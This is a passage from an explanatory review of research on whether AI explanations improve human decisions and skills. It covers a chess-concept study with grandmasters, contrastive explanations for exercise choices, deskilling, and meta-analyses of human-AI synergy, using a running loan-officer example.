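Each grandmaster first solved puzzles on three or four ideas, with four puzzles per idea. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same ideas. Nobody named or described the ideas, so the grandmasters had to work them out from the examples.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (points) |
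|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper reports that the fourth grandmaster gained 6 points, which would be consistent with a final score of 7 out of 16. The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But given how many scores rose and fell, the standard error must be at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 times its standard error, not seven times. If we count only the direction of each change, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

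Besides chance, two other things could explain the grandmasters' improvement. The AI students had a comparison group that trained on random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters had none, so they may have just learned to look for strange moves rather than learning the specific ideas. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think it is less likely for players who routinely look for non-obvious moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but each test had only four per idea, so the difficulty could easily have differed.

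A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores show that the grandmasters got better at anticipating a very strong player. They don't show whether the grandmasters won more games or remembered the ideas a month later. Schut and colleagues claim only a proof of concept, and the study makes it plausible that experts can learn from ideas extracted from a network's activations. It can't show how often this works or how much of the improvement came from the ideas.

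Teaching by example may suit this kind of knowledge. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another grandmaster-level network, but with only 50–65% accuracy in its deeper layers. If a network's best ideas don't match existing chess terms, a verbal explanation may distort them.

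### Predicting what the learner would choose

A good teacher also addresses the mistake a student is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI adviser built to do this. People who ask why the AI chose one option usually have another in mind, so the program predicts that other option and explains why the AI's choice is better.

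Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, but most people would choose resistance training. An ordinary, one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and that Natalie can do it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation compares pilates with resistance training, which may build more muscle but does much less for flexibility.

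The program scores each exercise by how well it matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, weighting each kind of match. One set of weights is based on how an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, ranked exercises for various fictional people. A second set is based on choices made by members of the public. This simplified version uses invented numbers and only two goals.

| | Builds muscle | Builds flexibility | Expert's score (2 × muscle + 2 × flexibility) | Public's score (3 × muscle + 1 × flexibility) |
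|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilates | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Resistance training | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The expert's weights favour pilates, but the public's weights predict that people will choose resistance training. To find what to explain, the program compares the two exercises using the expert's weights. Pilates is 1 point worse for muscle and 2 points better for flexibility. GPT-4 then turns these differences into sentences.

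### Skill with and without the AI

In the experiment, 628 people answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The simulated AI gave the expert's answer 71% of the time. Otherwise it recommended the wrong answer people were most likely to choose.

| Help on the 14 questions | Wrong advice accepted | Right answers afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
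| None | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 59% | 43% |

The last column is adjusted for how well people did at the start. People who had seen contrasts with the predicted choice did significantly better afterwards than those who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The 8-point difference is less than half a question on a five-question test. While they had help, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 56% and 58%. People without AI were right roughly 30% of the time, and the AI alone was right 71% of the time.

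There is weaker evidence that predicting the person's choice is what helped. Comparing the AI's answer with the predicted choice did only 6 points better than comparing it with a random one, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If the aim was to correct the person's thinking, a comparison with their actual choice should have worked best, but it did no better than one with the predicted choice. Perhaps any sensible comparison helps people learn. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs, so the random comparisons were still fairly informative. They also used one model of the average person, and a model of each individual might do better.

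Everyone in the experiment who saw the AI's recommendation also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much people would have learned from the advice alone. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment on building styles, advice without explanations accounted for most of the improvement in people's accuracy when they later worked without help.

The contrasts also didn't help people reject wrong advice. One reason is that when the AI was wrong, the exercise it compared with its own choice was wrong too, so people who trusted the comparison were choosing between two wrong answers. Including the right answer among the alternatives might reduce overreliance, but the experiment didn't test this.

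How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they improved, and those who enjoyed the task more improved very slightly less. Making people choose before seeing the contrast made them feel less competent and less free than showing them the contrast first, but there was no clear difference in how much they learned.

If the results carried over to a bank, the choice between the two displays would depend on how often officers work without the AI. Suppose the contrasts really do cost 2 points of accuracy with the AI and add 8 points without it. If u is the share of decisions made without the AI, they improve the average when

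8u > 2(1 − u),

or when officers make more than a fifth of their decisions alone. The 2-point cost may not be real, however, and if it isn't, the contrasts are better at any level of use. A yes-or-no loan decision leaves little room for predicting what the officer has in mind, but a choice among several loan sizes would suit the method.

### The case for explanations as training

In *Boosting human competences with interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence* (2024), Stefan Herzog of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and Matija Franklin argued that explanations can build people's abilities. In this research, a boost is anything that improves people's competence so that they can decide better for themselves, whereas a nudge only steers them towards a particular choice.

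Franklin had drawn the same distinction in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Teaching people to use a simple decision tree is a boost, because they can keep using it in new situations. Boosts work only if people know about them and want to improve. Explanations of a whole model might also be boosts, and so might counterfactuals, which could show people how the AI works or help them find its errors. Franklin left open whether an explanation of a single recommendation teaches anything lasting or only improves the decision at hand.

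At the bank, the explanation "her missed payments led to this recommendation" might persuade an officer to refuse one applicant. An officer who learned that missed payments matter much less after two years of clean records could apply that rule to every applicant. This is a boost only if the rule is true of borrowers as well as of the model, and the officer remembers it. The wrong explanations of building styles failed the first condition, and the hard-to-remember decision trees failed the second.

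Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations could direct people's attention to the features that matter, and they tentatively link explanations combined with outcome feedback to better joint performance. They also note that people learn well from accurate, prompt feedback and badly from noisy or late feedback. Good feedback is hard to get in lending, because loans take years to repay and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Loan officers could instead practise on old loans with known outcomes. They would make a decision, read the explanation and then see whether the borrower repaid, although these records would still leave out refused applicants.

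### The risk of losing skill

People who rely on AI may instead stop practising and lose skills they already have. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of people who had for years used a system for managing fixed assets. Their accounting skills had declined, but this became clear only after the system was gone.

Explanations don't necessarily prevent this. Buçinca and colleagues also cite Gajos and Mamykina, who found that AI recommendations with explanations didn't improve people's skills, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* contrasts this with asking a colleague for help, which typically teaches workers something. It adds that AI help can make people overestimate how well they would do similar tasks in future. An overconfident officer has little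 reason to practise, and a bank that relied on officers' own assessments could miss the decline.

The exercise experiment is a short-term test of this concern because it measured people's unaided skill before and after they used the AI. It found no sign of harm. Every group that had used the AI scored higher afterwards than the group that hadn't, although the 7-point lead of the group given one-sided explanations was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the participants were beginners with little skill to lose, and they used the AI for only 14 questions.

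An experienced loan officer who uses a model every day for five years is in a different position from a beginner. A bank could study such officers by randomly assigning some of them to decide a share of their applications without the AI, then testing everyone on the same old files a year later. Adding a group that sees contrastive explanations would show whether these help experienced officers keep their skills, as well as helping beginners acquire them.

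## What the experiments show when pooled

Many of the experiments described so far had too few participants to detect a small benefit from explanations. A meta-analysis can sometimes detect one by combining the results of many experiments into a single estimate. Since one experiment may count missed defects and another misjudged reviews, researchers first convert each result into a standardised effect size, such as Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

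Suppose loan officers get 76 of 100 decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 8. An explanation that raised the average to 80 would have an effect of 4 / 8 = 0.5.

Pooling gives more weight to more precise results, but it can't remove a flaw that most of the experiments share. The average can also hide large differences. If explanations help by 0.5 in one experiment and harm by 0.5 in another, the average is zero. Researchers therefore report I², the percentage of the variation between results that is not due to sampling error.

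### People with AI compared with either alone

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and yielded 370 effect sizes.

People typically did better with AI than without it (augmentation 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI would have done alone (synergy −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The same was true of the loan officer who saw no explanation in the example with 100 decisions.

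Results varied widely, with an I² of 97.7% for synergy. Synergy was 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. One team used the same design for several tasks, two of which show this contrast.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who reached 90% on the bird task with the AI must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, and more if they rejected any of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone warned against concluding that companies should stop combining people and AI.

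Explanations made no significant difference. Synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and augmentation was 0.62 with them and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers study explanations less and how people and AI divide the work more. The comparison only weakly supports this, because many of the results with and without explanations come from different experiments, with different tasks, people and models. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspected that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

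### What explanations add to the AI's advice

A fairer test compares groups within the same experiment. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, did this for 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks where each decision was either right or wrong. The comparison between AI support with explanations and no support covered 4,589 people, and the comparison between AI support with and without explanations covered 7,706.

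The last column below converts each effect into the probability that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, assuming scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. With no effect, the probability would be 50%.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval | Person with explanations scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
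| With AI-only support, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |
| – low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51% |
| – some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 53% |
| – high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 58% |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 53% |
| – example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 52% |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | 49% |

Most of the benefit in the first row therefore comes from the AI's advice. With the loan officers' standard deviation of 8, an effect of 0.09 would mean 0.7 more correct decisions per 100, but the officers would have to spend time reading 100 explanations. A bank that loses thousands of euros on a bad loan might still find this worthwhile, if it could be sure the gain was real.

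An effect this small also helps explain why single experiments disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group. With 100 people in each, random differences between the groups would usually affect the result more than the explanation would.

Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The most common problem was that researchers hadn't said how they assigned people to groups or checked that the groups were similar at the start. Some studies had also excluded many participants or had no published analysis plan. Haag rated a study as low risk if its only problem was the missing plan, so a stricter standard would put fewer studies in that group. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06). The low-risk studies make a large average benefit unlikely, but their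 interval extends to 0.14, so a small benefit remains possible.

Haag found no significant difference between the types of explanation (p = 0.49) and concludes that type doesn't systematically affect performance. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are too wide to support this, since either type could be moderately helpful or slightly harmful. Haag favors an account based on cognitive fit, in which the same display can suit one task and not another. The analysis couldn't test this account because the pooled studies rarely measured fit.

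### Why a higher score may not mean better judgement

The average gain also doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If the AI is accurate enough, any display that makes people follow its advice more often will raise their scores, as the persuasive explanation did in the example with 100 decisions.

Haag pooled only overall accuracy. He couldn't examine how the AI's accuracy or the validity of the explanations influenced the effect, because most studies didn't report these factors or differed too little on them. The effect of 0.09 could therefore come from better judgement, greater compliance with the AI, or both.

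A small average could also mean that many of the explanations gave people little useful information they weren't already using. For example, a loan officer who already notices every missed payment gains nothing from a display that highlights them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether texts were positive or negative. They estimated how well an ideal decision-maker could do with only people's own answers, and how well with the explanations added. The two results were very close, so the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already used. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss.

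### The missing feedback

Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 results look so poor because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had no outcome feedback, no practice and only 30 decisions. An officer in such a study could read 30 explanations without discovering that the model tends to be wrong when it cites old missed payments.

In a version of their paper dated 27 August 2026, they divide the same 370 effect sizes by whether people received feedback.

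| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Among results with explanations, estimated synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it (interval 0 to 0.94). Among results without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is.

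The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. None of the ten studies with feedback randomly assigned who received it. The estimate of 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. That matters because people can reach zero without telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If the AI is better than they are, feedback may just teach them to copy it, which would raise their score to the AI's but not above it.

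According to the paper's supplement, only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations. One was the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, making synergy easier to achieve. All participants got feedback, yet explanations added no significant gain. The much later experiment by Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after every decision, and its written rationales didn't improve accuracy either.

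Berger and colleagues checked for other causes by repeating the analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The direction of the results stayed the same, which makes it less likely that any one of those features explains the pattern, though several together still could. The two estimates for explanations use 24 and 148 effect sizes, 172 in all, but Vaccaro and colleagues list only 142 with explanations, and the difference is unexplained.

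In three studies with data on each decision, people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time only when the display gave them informative signals. Averaging over a whole session hides such learning, so Berger and colleagues may be right that their analysis understates it. Researchers could test the main claim by randomly assigning people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and comparing their later decisions. If the claim is right, explanations should help more in the groups with feedback.

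### Tasks that don't give people enough information

In another objection, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can't call people's decisions flawed unless a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information provided. They also separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has decided sensibly, even if the day stays dry.

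One of their examples is an experiment on booking flights, with these payoffs:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If q is the probability of a delay, booking is the better choice when

0.5(1 − q) − q > −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q,

which means when q is below about 36%.

Suppose an AI correctly identifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and predicts that a particular flight will be late. If one flight in ten is late overall, that flight has only a 31% chance of being late, and a rational participant should book it anyway. If half of all flights are late, the chance is 80%, and the participant should not book. The screen looks the same in both cases, so participants can't work out whether to follow the AI unless they know how common delays are.

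In a simpler version of this experiment, which penalizes both errors equally, the researchers find that explanations lead people to accept more wrong advice, and they conclude that explanations promote overreliance. Hullman and colleagues object that participants may have made reasonable guesses about facts the researchers never told them.

The published version, Hullman et al. (2025), applies this standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. The standard was relevant to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, three did so in some conditions, 25 did not, and four were unclear. Only seven of the 39 consistently judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay. Researchers often told participants the AI's accuracy in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its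 accuracy was different.

This objection is strong against the claim that people are irrational, but weaker against the finding that explanations add little. If people are randomly assigned to two groups that lack the same information, a difference in their scores still measures the explanation's effect under those conditions. The effect might be larger if people knew how often flights were late, because they could then make better use of the explanation.

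The objection also matters more for some tasks than for others. A maze or a logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, but nobody can judge a borderline loan well without knowing roughly how many similar borrowers default. People can learn this from feedback, but slowly. In 30 decisions with an AI that is right 80% of the time, they would see only about six errors, too few to learn which kinds of explanation come with them.

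### Newer models and longer use

The search for the 2024 meta-analysis ended in June 2023, before reasoning models existed. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the evidence with a system in which AI agents find papers, extract the results and repeat the analysis as new studies appear. The system covers only generative AI, and by 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

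The overall pattern was the same as before. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and synergy, measurable in only 171 of the effect sizes, was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). But this time augmentation was greater when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

The new result compares people who have AI with people who have none, so it doesn't contradict Haag's. Studies with explanations may have had larger gains because their AI was more accurate, or because people used it for different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they didn't correct for the number of features they tested. They also found that smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes.

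None of these analyses gives a separate estimate for reasoning traces. Haag's analysis covers feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, while *AutoAnalysis* reports one result for explanations in general. New experiments still find small effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and did not measurably reduce people's ability to override wrong advice.

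The effects of long-term use are even less clear. All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 data came from laboratory or online experiments, and 332 came from studies with a single session. Haag left out experiments that showed explanations only after a task, to help people with the next one, and *AutoAnalysis* doesn't establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. People in the typical study made 30 decisions. A loan officer could make that many in a day or two, before having time to get used to the model, learn its weaknesses or stop reading its explanations.
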